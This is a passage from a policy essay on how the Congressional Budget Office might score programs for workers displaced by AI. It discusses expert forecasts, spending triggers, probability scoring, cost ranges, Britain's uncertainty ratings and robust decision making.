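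Depending on the question, 11 to 21 percent of the economists also gave inconsistent forecasts, with overall ranges too narrow to fit the probability and outcomes they had assigned to the rapid scenario. Only about 3 percent of the experts contacted finished the survey. The superforecasters had earned their reputation largely on geopolitical questions, and a good record there may not carry over to the job market of 2050.

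Karger and colleagues also used the survey to divide the variation in economists' forecasts into a part due to AI progress and a part due to its economic effects, and found that the second part was larger. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued that forecasters differ mainly over how fast AI will improve. If Karger and colleagues are right, most of the disagreement about jobs would remain even if CBO knew exactly how capable AI will be in 2030. This is the strongest support in the survey for calling the uncertainty deep, because it means that experts disagree about the economic model as well as the probabilities.

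### What the labor market shows so far

Unemployment has not surged in the latest data. The rate fell to 4.0 percent in November 2026 (Rainey 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). Employers cut 6,000 jobs, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. The rate fell because people left the labor force, which has shrunk by 1 million over the past year. Analysts disagreed about what this meant. Carl Weinberg of the research firm High Frequency Economics called the report "awesomely strong" and thought the economy was at or near full employment.

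The participation rate was 61.8 percent in November, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures in Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). It had been 62.6 percent in January 2025, and the economists in the survey expected it to reach 61.0 percent by the start of 2030. Half of the decline they expected over five years happened in less than two years. AI may have contributed, but so may an aging population, which CBO expects to slow the growth of the labor supply, and stricter immigration enforcement, which Fortune links to part of the coming shortfall in workers.

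Researchers who looked directly for AI's effect have found mixed results, which Karger and colleagues summarize. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 13 percent relative to other workers after generative AI spread. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but it was not strongly linked to whether their employers had adopted AI. Martha Gimbel and colleagues found that the mix of occupations in the United States had stayed broadly stable. J. Scott Davis of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas found that employment in highly exposed sectors had lagged since late 2022, but wages there had not fallen.

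Even if AI caused the whole decline in employment among young workers, that decline might add little to the cost of a displaced-worker program, because companies can employ fewer 22-year-olds by hiring fewer of them, without laying anyone off.

The number of layoffs that employers attribute to AI varies too much from month to month to support a forecast. Employers attributed 20,992 announced cuts to AI in November, 28 percent of the total and more than 16 times October's number, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report that uses the Challenger figures. October's number was therefore at most about 1,300, or 3 percent of the 43,994 cuts announced that month. Multiplying the monthly figure by twelve would give a forecast of fewer than 16,000 such layoffs a year from October's number and about 252,000 from November's.

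Announcements are also a poor guide to when people will lose their jobs. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030 (Blumenfeld 2026, *Challenger Report*). Some of those workers may retire or leave before the company cuts their jobs. Total announced cuts in the first eleven months of 2026 were 41 percent lower than a year earlier, so cuts blamed on AI rose while cuts overall fell.

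### Four scenarios without probabilities

Dynan and colleagues present four scenarios for the next 30 years. They assign no probabilities to the scenarios because doing so seemed "exceedingly difficult". Each scenario adds to the AI effect that CBO already assumes.

| Scenario | Extra productivity growth a year | Reduction in workers | Who receives the extra income | Federal debt after 30 years |
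|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Everyone gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | 136% of GDP |
| 2. Inequality rises | 0.5 points | None | The top fifth | 126% |
| 3. Jobs disappear and new ones emerge | 0.5 points | 2 percent | The top fifth | 126% |
| 4. Permanent displacement | 1 point | 6 percent | Owners of capital in the top fifth | 126% |

Federal debt is now 101 percent of GDP, and CBO projects 175 percent in 30 years. If policy does not change, debt in every scenario is 39 to 49 points below CBO's projection, though still above today's level. In the first scenario, 30 of the 39 points come from spending growing more slowly than the economy. For example, Social Security payments to people who have already retired rise with prices, not wages. Dynan and colleagues warn that part of this improvement may not happen, because Congress has tended to keep much of the budget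 roughly stable relative to GDP.

AI adds twice as much to annual productivity growth in the fourth scenario as in the second, but debt ends up the same in both because the government taxes income from capital more lightly than income from work. If the extra income went to both workers and owners in the top fifth, debt would be about 81 percent of GDP, 94 percentage points below CBO's projection.

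These debt figures do not show that AI would pay for a program for displaced workers. Dynan and colleagues did not estimate the third scenario separately from the second, so its figure leaves out the additional benefits that people without work would claim. The fourth scenario also starts from the second and makes no separate allowance for such benefits. Any new program would be a further cost.

The scenarios also omit how many people would lose their jobs to AI each year, which is needed to estimate a program's cost. In the third scenario, AI keeps about 3 million people out of work at any given time, more than the 1.5 to 2 million manufacturing jobs that the United States lost to Chinese competition between 2000 and 2007. If each person stayed out of work for three years, about 1 million people would lose their jobs each year. If each found work after a year, about 3 million would. That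 would be an increase of 17 or 50 percent over the 6.0 million people who start unemployment benefits each year.

Early data also would not show which scenario was unfolding. In the third, unemployment rises by one percentage point over a decade, or about 0.1 points a year, which is as much as the rate moved between October and November 2026. The fourth scenario is the most severe, but its effects build up over three decades, so it could look mild for years. Dynan and colleagues point out that a gradual loss of jobs is also easier to absorb, because some workers retire and new ones choose other fields.

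To get a single estimate from these scenarios, a forecaster has to assign each one a probability, and the estimate depends heavily on that choice. If the four probabilities are 40, 40, 15 and 5 percent, the average reduction is 0.6 percent of workers, or about 1 million people. If they are 10, 10, 40 and 40 percent, it is 3.2 percent, or about 5.4 million. Labor market data from late 2026 do not clearly rule out either set of probabilities.

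### Is withholding the odds a judgment too?

Many economists would reject the second premise because they think the odds can be estimated from history. Dynan and colleagues cite Charles Jones's finding that output per person has grown at a fairly stable rate for 150 years, even as major technologies arrived. Economists in the survey gave similar reasons for expecting growth to stay near its trend, even though they thought moderate or rapid AI progress more likely than not. They noted that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to affect productivity. Similarly, unemployment fell soon after the warnings about automation in the 1960s. On this view, AI is like earlier major technologies, which typically did not cause lasting mass unemployment.

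These critics can add that forecasters who give no probabilities are still making a judgment. Dynan and colleagues illustrated four outcomes and left out one in which AI has only small effects, which they acknowledge is possible. A legislator who sees job losses of 0, 0, 2 and 6 percent side by side may treat them as equally likely. CBO cannot avoid making a judgment either. If its baseline contains no wave of AI layoffs, CBO in effect treats such a wave as too unlikely to matter whenever it scores a bill.

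The historical record is of limited use for estimating a program's cost, because it describes output and the cost depends on layoffs. Steady long-run economic growth did not prevent the auto layoffs of 1980 or protect the telephone operators whom mechanical switches replaced. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross, whose research Dynan and colleagues cite, found that a decade later these operators tended to be in lower-paying occupations or to have stopped working.

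Forecasters could instead build a reference class from episodes like these. It would be a reasonable guide to how large a displacement can be but a poor guide to how often large ones occur, because researchers study such episodes for their size and give less attention to occupations that adjusted with little disruption.

AI may also not belong in the same class as earlier technologies. Mechanical switches replaced one occupation, while in the rapid scenario AI would outperform people at most tasks. A forecaster could allow for this by giving most of the weight to history and the rest to the rapid scenario. But this requires a probability for the rapid scenario, and the middle half of economists' estimates span a factor of three. It also requires an estimate of job losses in that scenario, where their forecasts differ most.

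The criticism about hidden judgments is harder to answer and seems largely right. Dynan and colleagues had a good reason to leave out the odds, because they were comparing policies to find ones that would work in several scenarios. CBO, however, has to produce a figure. It could state its odds, label them as a judgment and show how the cost changes under different ones. A single score would then be much less misleading, even if the odds were weakly supported. The argument's conclusion therefore applies to a single number published alone, not to every attempt to put a probability on job losses.

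Some decisions also require less precise odds than a budget score does. Dynan and colleagues argue that waiting for clearer evidence can itself do harm. Much of the policy debate about Chinese imports took place only after the damage had become entrenched. Dynan and colleagues suggest starting a modernized form of TAA on a limited scale, which Congress could expand if the worse scenarios came true. GovAI says Congress could misallocate money if it overreacts and leave workers without support if it prepares too little.

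Such a program works as insurance only if it costs little when AI displaces few people. Dynan and colleagues think the costs in that case "might not be large", but they did not estimate them. Estimators could do so without forecasting job losses from AI, because nearly all claimants would come from ordinary layoffs.

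## Single-number scores and programs with spending triggers

Legislators who want help to begin only if AI displaces many people can write a trigger into the law, a rule that starts or enlarges spending when a measure such as the unemployment rate passes a set level. A program with a trigger may cost nothing for years and then cost billions, but CBO must give it a single score. That score depends heavily on how estimators treat the years when the trigger fires.

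### Why budget rules need one number

In its 2025 primer on uncertainty, CBO describes its estimates as a specific amount, which lawmakers can use to enforce budget rules, instead of a range. CBO (2026) calls its baseline the benchmark for deciding whether a bill is subject to enforcement procedures. Under budget rules, a bill either stays within its limit or exceeds it. If a committee could add $10 billion to spending and CBO reported that its bill would cost between zero and $60 billion, someone would still have to pick a figure from the range, and the bill's sponsors would want the lowest one.

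Legislators pay close attention to the score. Sarin (2026) notes in *Broken Budgeting* that some members of Congress refused to vote on the Build Back Better bill, the Biden administration's large social spending package, until CBO had scored it. Sarin also cites Abbe Gluck and Lisa Bressman's research on congressional drafters, one of whom told them that "you live and die by the score". They found that drafters routinely change a bill's text to meet a budget target.

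CBO aims for the middle of the likely outcomes, which is a sensible standard for most bills. If the actual cost is about as likely to be above the estimate as below it, overestimates and underestimates offset each other across many bills.

### When costs are lopsided

A central forecast is a poor guide when a program can cost far more than expected but not much less. Suppose a program pays out $20 billion in any year when unemployment is above 7 percent and nothing in other years. CBO's February 2026 baseline projects unemployment between 4.2 and 4.6 percent through 2036, so the program would cost nothing under the central forecast.

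Now suppose that unemployment has a 10 percent chance of passing 7 percent in any year. The program's expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is:

10% × $20 billion + 90% × $0 = $2 billion a year

In any year, the government would pay either $20 billion or nothing, never $2 billion. But $2 billion is what the program would cost per year on average over a long period, and a score of zero could be too low but never too high.

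CBO's economic forecast already allows for the average probability of a recession, but an estimate based on that forecast can still miss triggered spending. Suppose unemployment would be 4.5 percent in a normal year and 8 percent in a recession. With a 10 percent chance of recession, the average is 4.85 percent. A forecaster who compares that average with the 7 percent threshold will project no triggered spending, even though a recession would activate the trigger. Estimators need to calculate the program's cost at each possible unemployment rate and then average those costs, weighted by probability.

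The expected cost over the score's ten years is $20 billion. If the years were independent, the trigger would have a 35 percent chance of never firing, a 39 percent chance of firing in one year and a 26 percent chance of firing in more than one. The most likely total would also be $20 billion.

Years of high unemployment tend to cluster, however. After the 2008 financial crisis, the rate stayed above 7 percent for almost five years. If the decade has a one-in-three chance of a single three-year spell of high unemployment, the average chance per year is still 10 percent and the expected cost is still $20 billion. But the program now has a two-thirds chance of costing nothing and a one-third chance of costing $60 billion, so the median cost is zero.

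Expected values also add up correctly across bills, but medians do not. If Congress passed ten unrelated laws like this one, the median cost of each would be zero, so the medians would sum to zero. The expected total cost would be $200 billion, and the chance that none of the laws cost anything would be less than 2 percent.

### One-sided bets

CBO's analysts faced this problem during the 1995–96 farm bill debate, and *Calling the One-Sided Bet* (Jagger and Hull 1997) describes how they dealt with it. A one-sided bet is a change in a program's rules that does not affect the estimated cost if the baseline forecast is right, but can change the actual cost in only one direction if events differ from the forecast.

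The bets in the farm bill concerned government loans to farmers, secured by their crops. Roughly speaking, these loans cost the government money when the market price of a crop fell below the loan rate, the amount lent per bushel. CBO's baseline prices were so far above the loan rates that raising or lowering the rates hardly changed a standard score.

Suppose the loan rate is $2.00 a bushel, the forecast price is $3.00, and the price has a one-in-ten chance of falling to $1.80. The expected cost is 2 cents a bushel. Raising the loan rate to $2.20 doubles it to 4 cents, but a score based only on the forecast price would be zero at either loan rate. Congress could therefore have promised farmers more protection without having to pay for it under the budget rules.

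CBO's analysts began to weight a range of possible prices by their probabilities, which they called probability scoring. Under this method, proposals to raise loan rates had a cost and proposals to lower them produced savings. The final 1996 law capped future loan rates for grains and cotton, the first such caps since 1986, when the government began setting the rates by a formula based on average prices. Congressional staff told CBO that without the scored savings Congress probably would not have adopted the caps and might even have raised the rates. This was the staff's opinion, given to the agency that had devised the method, but it fits Gluck and Bressman's finding that drafters adjust bills to the score.

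CBO later published two papers on the subject. *Estimating the Costs of One-Sided Bets* (Beider 1999) covers proposals with asymmetric uncertainties, and *Estimating the Cost of One-Sided Bets* (CBO 2020) covers spending triggers. When a program's cost depends on whether an uncertain variable reaches a trigger level, CBO considers a range of outcomes and the probability of each. The estimate is still a single number, so Congress can use it to enforce budget rules.

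An expected value is hard to check against actual spending. By CBO's usual measure of error, a projection of $2 billion in the example would be 90 percent too low in a year when the trigger fired. In other years the percentage error could not be calculated, because actual spending would be zero. Even if the 10 percent probability were exactly right, the projection would be wrong every year, and it would take decades to check the probability.

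### Extended unemployment benefits

The Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance* (2019) describes Extended Benefits, a permanent program that adds weeks to regular unemployment benefits in states where unemployment passes certain levels. CBO's baseline projects the program's cost for each of the next ten years. If those projections are expected values, they should include some money for recessions even when the central forecast doesn't contain a recession.

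The March 2016 baseline from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) included $175 million for Extended Benefits in fiscal 2020, $270 million in 2021 and about $2.3 billion for 2017 through 2026. The table doesn't explain how CBO calculated these amounts. CBO projected unemployment of 5.0 percent in every year from 2020 to 2026, yet projected spending on Extended Benefits jumped from $180 million in 2023 to $490 million in 2024. A calculation from the national unemployment rate alone would have given steadier amounts. In CBO's February 2026 baseline, spending on Extended Benefits rises from $105 million in 2026 to $190 million in 2032, although projected unemployment falls from 4.6 to 4.3 percent. These patterns suggest that CBO makes some allowance for outcomes worse than its central forecast, either in particular states or in the whole country.

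Older projections look more like central forecasts. In a 2003 statement on unemployment insurance, CBO expected unemployment to fall from 6.0 percent in 2003 to 5.4 percent in 2004, and spending on Extended Benefits to decline sharply after rising in 2003. The March 2007 baseline, in CBO's *Unemployment Compensation* (2007), had $10 million a year for Extended Benefits through 2017, which looks like a token amount.

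The recession that began at the end of 2007 shows how far off such an amount can be. The later projections in this table come from CBO's *Unemployment Compensation* (2008) and its 2009 and 2010 editions.

| CBO baseline | Extended Benefits in fiscal 2010, $ millions | People starting regular benefits in fiscal 2010, millions |
|---|---|---|
| March 2007 | 10 | n.a. |
| January 2008 | 42 | 9.2 |
| January 2009 | 2,400 | 13.8 |
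| January 2010 | 7,605 | 15.3 |

Between January 2008 and January 2009, CBO raised its projection of new claims by half and its projection of Extended Benefits by a factor of 57. Part of the later increase came from a law that made the funding of Extended Benefits entirely federal, as CBO's *Unemployment Insurance in the Wake of the Recent Recession* (2012) explains. The change gave states a reason to adopt optional triggers that were easier to meet.

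The January 2009 figure of $2.4 billion is therefore a better guide to what a severe recession would cost under the ordinary rules. If severe years cost that much and other years cost nothing, an expected value of $10 million implies one severe year in 240, which is far too few, while $175 million implies a plausible one in 14. CBO's 2016 figure for fiscal 2020 could therefore be a reasonable long-run average, though the table doesn't confirm that CBO calculated it as one. The projection for 2020 was also unstable, at $55 million in CBO's January 2010 baseline and $405 million in April 2014.

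### What happened in the pandemic

The pandemic is a poor test of the $175 million figure because Congress did not rely on the trigger alone. In March 2020 it created temporary programs, including one that, like Extended Benefits, paid extra weeks of benefits. That program had paid out $26 billion by December 19, according to InsideSources, an opinion site that compared CBO's estimates with Labor Department data. That is 58 times what CBO's 2016 baseline included for Extended Benefits in fiscal 2020 and 2021 combined. Little of the gap is forecasting error, because a baseline assumes current law and the temporary program did not exist in 2016.

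Congress had responded similarly to the previous recession. In its January 2010 baseline, CBO expected $35.3 billion of spending that year on emergency benefits Congress had added, almost five times the amount for Extended Benefits. The March 2007 baseline had projected about $205 billion for all unemployment benefits from fiscal 2008 to 2012, but they actually cost about $520 billion over roughly those five years.

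These emergency laws put triggers at a disadvantage in scoring. When Congress passes a program with a trigger, the score includes the program's expected cost. The baseline leaves out the emergency aid that Congress would probably approve in the next crisis, because Congress has not passed it yet. The score can therefore be an accurate forecast of the program's payments and still overstate how much it adds to total spending, since some of the payments would replace emergency aid.

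Estimators also need to know what a program will cost once its trigger fires, which can be as uncertain as the probability. When Congress passed the March 2020 law, the recession had already begun, so estimators no longer had to guess whether one would happen. CBO still estimated that the three main unemployment programs would cost $262 billion, and the government had paid $384 billion by December 19. The errors went in both directions:

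| Program | CBO estimate, $ billions | Paid by December 19, 2020, $ billions |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly supplement of $600 | 176 | 282 |
| Benefits for gig workers and others outside the regular system | 35 | 76 |
| Extra weeks of benefits | 51 | 26 |
| Total | 262 | 384 |

In total, the government had paid 47 percent more than CBO estimated. If the program in the invented example likewise paid about $29 billion instead of $20 billion when triggered, a score based on the correct 10 percent probability would still be about a third too low.

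The wording of a trigger can also end a program's benefits while people still need help. *Why Extended UI Benefits Turned Off Early in 33 States* describes how this happened after the fall of 2020. One of the main measures that trigger Extended Benefits counts only people on regular unemployment benefits. As people used up those benefits and moved to an extension program, they dropped out of the count. Extended Benefits switched off in 33 states and territories even though long-term unemployment was still high, and in some places rising. To score such a program, a forecaster has to predict the exact measure in the law, which can fall while unemployment rises.

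### A trigger for displacement by AI

Dynan and colleagues suggest that Congress could prepare for job losses from AI by legislating now for a form of TAA that would start if unemployment stayed above a preset threshold. They do not propose a threshold or say how long unemployment would have to stay above it. They warn that the idea's merits depend partly on what it would cost if the triggers did not work as intended.

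The length of time unemployment must stay high would affect both the program's cost and how quickly help arrives. A trigger that required unemployment above 7 percent for a year would have started the program after the 2008 financial crisis but not in 2020, when the rate fell below 7 percent after about six months. A long waiting period keeps the program from starting in a brief slump but delays help for people who lose their jobs early in a long one.

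A program with an unemployment threshold could fail to start even when workers suffer the losses it is meant to address. In Dynan and colleagues' most severe scenario, AI adds 2 percentage points to the unemployment rate over three decades. Added to CBO's 4.2 percent projection for 2036, that makes 6.2 percent, so unemployment would not reach a 7 percent threshold without a recession. The rate stays this low partly because many people in the scenario leave the labor force and are not counted as unemployed. Lowering the threshold to 6 percent would cover this case, but the program would then also start in milder recessions and cost more.

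A spending trigger could be based on the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have jobs. This share reflects both unemployment and people who have stopped looking for work. It also excludes most retirees, so an aging population affects it less than it affects the overall participation rate. But the share also falls in ordinary recessions, and it would not show whether AI caused a drop.

### Scoring a trigger without a history

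The main objection to an expected-value score for an AI trigger is that nobody can estimate how often the trigger would be activated. The method worked for crop loans because farm prices rise and fall every year, which provides a long record to estimate from. AI has not yet caused a wave of mass layoffs, so no comparable record exists.

CBO writes in its primer that without historical data, the timing or frequency of trigger events "can be especially hard to predict", but it does not offer a solution. It also lists new and emerging technologies among the subjects that often lack extensive historical data.

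CBO looks for the closest available evidence and makes a judgment. To estimate royalties on minerals from federal land, it combined an Interior Department report on gold production in Nevada, national production data and maps of mine locations. For a bill that gave service members more time to decide whether to pay into an education benefit, it had only limited information and estimated that 75 percent would take part. Both cases are less uncertain than the future of work, but they show that CBO can give a figure without a complete record.

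The objection is also weaker for a trigger tied to unemployment than for one tied to AI. An unemployment trigger fires in any deep recession, whatever the cause, and the long record of unemployment provides evidence for estimating how often that happens. The AI part of the score would still be a guess. In the invented example, ordinary recessions alone give the trigger a 10 percent chance of firing and an expected cost of $2 billion a year. If AI added 5 percentage points to that chance, the expected cost would be $3 billion a year. If it added 20 points, the expected cost would be $6 billion.

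A trigger tied to the number of layoffs that employers attribute to AI would have no such basis. Employers could also influence that number by choosing which reasons they give for layoffs.

If CBO scored the AI part at zero for lack of data, it would repeat the problem of the farm bill. Sponsors could promise $20 billion or $200 billion in a year of mass displacement, and either promise would appear to cost nothing. With a rough probability, the larger promise would at least score ten times as high as the smaller one, even if both scores were wrong. But a small change in that uncertain probability could decide whether a bill met its budget target, so sponsors would have a strong reason to argue for a low estimate.

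CBO could reduce this problem by publishing the probability and the payment next to the score. In the example, it would report an expected cost of $2 billion a year, based on a 10 percent chance of a $20 billion payment. Members who thought 10 percent was too low could recalculate the score, and everyone voting on the bill would see how much the government would owe if the trigger fired.

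## Ranges, scenarios and robustness tests

Publishing the probabilities behind a cost estimate helps legislators only if estimators can defend those probabilities, which they cannot do well for job losses from AI. Some economists therefore want governments to publish a range of costs. The United Kingdom publishes a central figure with a rating of how uncertain it is. Planners at the RAND Corporation, a research organization, developed a method that starts with the possible programs and tests each one against many futures.

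The choice matters because a score, even an inaccurate one, affects what goes into a bill. One congressional drafter, quoted by Sarin, described starting with a number and working back to "retrofit the policy to the score". In its first two years, wage insurance cost about half of what the average pace in its 2015 score implied, so its sponsors may have raised more money than the benefit needed.

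Sarin shows how much a budget estimate can depend on one assumption. The Joint Committee on Taxation estimated that raising the top tax rate on long-term capital gains to 25 percent would bring in $123.4 billion over ten years. That figure depends on how much people reduce their asset sales when the tax rises. The committee assumed an elasticity of about 0.7, which roughly means that doubling the tax would cut sales by 70 percent. Sarin reran the estimate with values from published research, changing nothing else, and got results ranging from a gain of $557.5 billion to a loss of $1.1 billion.

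Even small disagreements among specialists change the estimate. One research team put the response at 0.72 in 2015. In 2024, two of its members allowed people more time to react and preferred 0.6. By Sarin's figures, that revision alone would raise the estimate from $101 billion to between $148 billion and $201 billion.

### A low score and a high score

Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, thinks CBO should report this uncertainty in dollars. In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011), he uses the term "conventional certitude" for predictions that people generally accept as true although they may be wrong. His main example is CBO's estimate in March 2010 that the Affordable Care Act and a companion bill would reduce deficits by $138 billion over ten years. CBO's 25-page letter gave no measure of uncertainty for that figure, and newspapers largely reported it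 as fact.

For the following decade, the same letter gave only a "broad range" of savings, between 0.25 and 0.5 percent of GDP. CBO's director explained that changes in insurance coverage and medical practice made a detailed longer-term projection meaningless. Manski objects that such changes could begin soon after the law passed, which would make the first decade uncertain too, though less so than later years.

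Under Manski's proposal, CBO would publish a low score and a high score for each bill. If budget rules required one figure, CBO would choose a point between them by a fixed convention. Manski reads the Congressional Budget Act as permitting this. Benjamin Page, a CBO analyst, wrote in 2005 that a cost estimate must by its nature be a single figure. The guidelines for scoring can change only if CBO, the White House budget office and the two Budget Committees all agree.

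CBO has moved a little in this direction. In 2019 it began listing the main areas of uncertainty on the first page of its estimates, according to *Further Improving CBO's Cost Estimate Reports* (Brady, 2020). Earlier estimates usually discussed them several pages in. Manski reviewed an early draft of CBO's 2025 primer on uncertainty as an outside reader. Neither the new layout nor the primer puts a low and a high figure beside the score.

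### Building the interval

Manski has suggested two ways to find the ends of the range. The 2011 paper proposes that estimators vary the assumptions they are unsure of and report the lowest and highest results. *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (Manski 2018) suggests using the 10th and 90th percentiles of the distribution of possible costs. Since CBO aims for the middle of that distribution, it should have some idea of where those percentiles are.

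These methods can give very different ranges. Suppose each of the five factors in the cost equation could be 20 percent higher or lower than expected. Combining all the low values gives 33 percent of the central estimate, and combining all the high values gives 249 percent. A range between percentiles would be much narrower if the errors were independent, because all five would rarely go in the same direction. But calculating percentiles requires probabilities, which are difficult to estimate for AI.

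A wide range is more useful if readers can see which assumptions make it wide. Manski and Daniel Nagin showed the effect of each assumption in a study of whether young offenders in Utah were more likely to reoffend if they were confined or if they were treated outside an institution. When they assumed nothing about how judges chose sentences, the data supported only weak conclusions. Confinement appeared to increase reoffending when they assumed that judges tried to minimize reoffending, and to reduce it when they assumed that judges confined only the higher-risk offenders.

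Estimators could present the take-up of a displaced-worker program in the same way. Suppose officials certify 200,000 workers, and the sponsors have not yet decided whether workers must use up their state benefits first. Take-up of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) ran from 16 to 92 percent under its various rules, so the estimate would range from 32,000 to 184,000 recipients. If the bill includes the requirement, the relevant take-up rates are roughly 16 to 25 percent, and the range narrows to between 32,000 and 50,000. Most of the uncertainty in this case comes from a choice the sponsors can make.

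### What legislators would do with a range

In a story that Manski calls perhaps apocryphal, an economist gave President Lyndon Johnson a forecast as a range, and Johnson replied, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former CBO director, told Manski that Congress would be highly displeased to receive cost estimates as ranges. Manski responds that most people surveyed give sensible probabilistic predictions when asked, and he sees no reason to think legislators are less capable.

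While running CBO, Douglas Elmendorf said that when the agency published ranges, people cited whichever end suited their argument, which confused the discussion. Sarin replies that a range shows the public how sensitive an estimate is to its assumptions and may shift some attention from the score to a policy's other effects.

Single figures have not prevented this kind of argument either. In 2010, Holtz-Eakin rejected CBO's score of the health care law and published an estimate that the law would raise deficits by $562 billion, $700 billion more than CBO's figure. Neither estimate included a range. If both had, the two sides might at least have argued about the assumptions behind the difference.

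Publishing a range of cost estimates could still hurt some bills more than others. Charles Kahn, a former lawyer for the minority on the House Ways and Means Committee, said that "uncertainty gives opponents the upper hand". A program for workers displaced by AI would have a much wider range than a fixed annual grant to community colleges, and opponents could quote the highest estimate even if it was unlikely. Manski concedes that members of Congress have competing aims, and he leaves open whether better information would lead to better decisions.

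The need for a single figure is easier to deal with. A CBO staff member told Manski that scores have an official role in the federal accounts, and that all accounting systems use single figures. Manski accepts this. The government also needs one population figure for each state to divide House seats, although the census contains errors. But this need is no reason to hide a figure's uncertainty, and CBO could print the interval next to the score.

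For a program with a trigger, the estimate would depend heavily on how CBO picked a single figure from the interval. The invented program, for example, has a one-in-three chance of costing $60 billion over a decade and otherwise costs nothing. Its 10th percentile is zero and its 90th is $60 billion, so the midpoint is $30 billion, but the expected cost is $20 billion. If the chance of the $60 billion cost were 8 percent, both percentiles would be zero, and the interval would leave out the event Congress wrote the trigger for. Estimators would have to report a high case for such programs even when it falls outside the interval.

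### Britain's uncertainty ratings

The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) publishes a single cost estimate for each measure and grades its uncertainty. The department responsible for a new tax or benefit measure first estimates its cost in a note. OBR staff question the data and assumptions, sometimes in formal meetings, until they can endorse the estimate as "reasonable and central". The OBR's *Policy costings and our forecast* (2014) describes this process and says the OBR would use its own figure in its forecast if it disagreed with the Treasury's.

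"Central" has a precise meaning. According to Johal and Sousa (2016), in *Anti-avoidance costings*, there is a 50 percent chance that a measure will cost more than the estimate and a 50 percent chance that it will cost less, however uncertain the estimate is. The rating describes how much confidence readers should have in the figure. Since December 2014 the OBR has rated every costing on three criteria:

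- the quality of the data
- the complexity of the modelling
- how people might change their behavior in response

The scale has six steps, from low to very high. OBR staff identify which criterion causes the most concern and then assign an overall rating. The forecast report highlights measures rated "high" or "very high", and the OBR publishes a database of all the ratings.

In the four budget statements from December 2014 to November 2015, between 67 and 89 percent of measures against tax avoidance received one of the three highest ratings, compared with 20 to 45 percent of other measures. This difference is sensible because tax avoiders are already changing their behavior to pay less, and officials have little data on money they have failed to collect.

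This system avoids Elmendorf's problem because it gives no lower or upper figure for anyone to quote. But a budget committee would most want to know how much money "high" represents and whether a bad outcome would be much further from the estimate than a good one, and the rating shows neither. The second question is the main concern with a program for laid-off workers.

An OBR review by Johal and Sousa checked the costings of 59 measures against tax avoidance, evasion and error that the government announced and implemented between 2010 and 2015. Most measures raised close to the expected amount, but more fell short than exceeded it, and they generally took longer to become fully effective than the costings assumed. Some errors were large. According to the OBR's *Evaluation of anti-avoidance measures*, a set of charges on homes held through companies was on course to raise about £900 million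 over the forecast period, compared with an original costing of £270 million. The costing had greatly underestimated the number and value of these homes.

OBR's *Evaluation of HMRC anti-avoidance and operational measures* later examined 19 costings in six categories. In five categories, the measures raised between 15 and 65 percent less than expected. The OBR had picked most of the 19 because it already knew they were inaccurate, so they are not representative of all costings. Of the more than 80 measures it had evaluated by then, about as many exceeded their estimates as fell short. Among the measures with the largest expected yields, more fell short. The OBR found no common cause that would justify a standard correction.

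These checks are valuable, but they do not establish that the ratings work. They concentrate on measures that usually receive high ratings, so they cannot show whether costings with low ratings turn out to be more accurate. They are also almost entirely about tax revenue, and the OBR does not routinely revisit other measures once they are in force. By early 2016 it had almost 700 measures to keep track of. Even when it does revisit a measure, it rarely knows what would have happened without it. The same problem makes CBO's scores hard to check.

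Uncertainty ratings also don't affect the budget arithmetic, so a pound of revenue rated "very high" for uncertainty pays for as much spending as a pound rated low. The OBR regards this as a risk to the public finances, because governments have relied increasingly on uncertain revenue from tax enforcement to pay for tax cuts whose cost is relatively certain. Sponsors of an American bill could do the same, for instance by paying for wage insurance with optimistic estimates of the revenue from better tax collection.

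### Testing programs against many futures

In the early 2000s, Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making, a method for problems in which experts cannot agree on the odds. Analysts list possible policies, run each one through a model of many different futures, and look for the conditions in which it fails. They then improve the policies and repeat the test until they find one that does tolerably well in most of the futures. Analysts using other methods usually settle on a forecast first and then look for the policy that suits it. Water agencies in the western United States have used robust decision making to plan for droughts.

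A hypothetical test of TAA in the summer of 1979 illustrates the steps. It compares three versions of the program's income support. The first has no cap, like the real program. The second is capped at $300 million a year, slightly more than TAA was spending. The third has the same cap plus a $700 million reserve that can be used when claims exceed the cap.

Legislators would then decide what counts as failure. Suppose a version fails if it costs more than $1 billion a year or pays less than half of what workers claim. The analysts run each version through 64 scenarios, which combine 16 recipient counts (from 50,000 to 800,000) with four average payments (from $1,500 to $3,000).

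| Version | Fails if claims exceed | Futures in which it fails | Result with fiscal 1980's claims of $1,622 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | $1,000 million | 27 of 64 | Fails: costs too much |
| $300 million cap | $600 million | 42 of 64 | Fails: pays 18 percent of claims |
| Cap with reserve | $2,000 million | 3 of 64 | Passes: pays 62 percent of claims |

The pattern of failures is more informative than their number. The uncapped version fails when both the number of recipients and the payment per person are high. With the 1980 number of recipients and the 1978 average payment, it would have passed. A real study would include many more factors and thousands of futures, and analysts would use software to search for such combinations.

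The results depend on the analysts' and legislators' choices. If the analysts had stopped at 400,000 recipients, which was still two and a half times the 1978 figure, the uncapped version would have failed in only 2 of 32 futures. If legislators had insisted on paying three quarters of claims, the version with a reserve would have failed in 1980 too. The test gives 800,000 recipients the same weight as 150,000, which was far more likely in a normal year, so the counts of failures are not probabilities.

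Practitioners of the method accept that these are judgments and try to state them explicitly. They leave probabilities until the end, when they ask how likely a bad future would have to be before a different policy became the better choice. People who disagree about the odds may still agree about the policy.

Suppose Congress is deciding how to prepare for a wave of layoffs that may never come. The invented figures below are total costs to the public, in billions of dollars, including the income that workers lose. Regret is how much more a choice costs than the best choice for that future.

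| Choice | Cost without a wave | Cost with a wave | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Start a small program that can expand | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Start a full program now | 4 | 4 | 4 |

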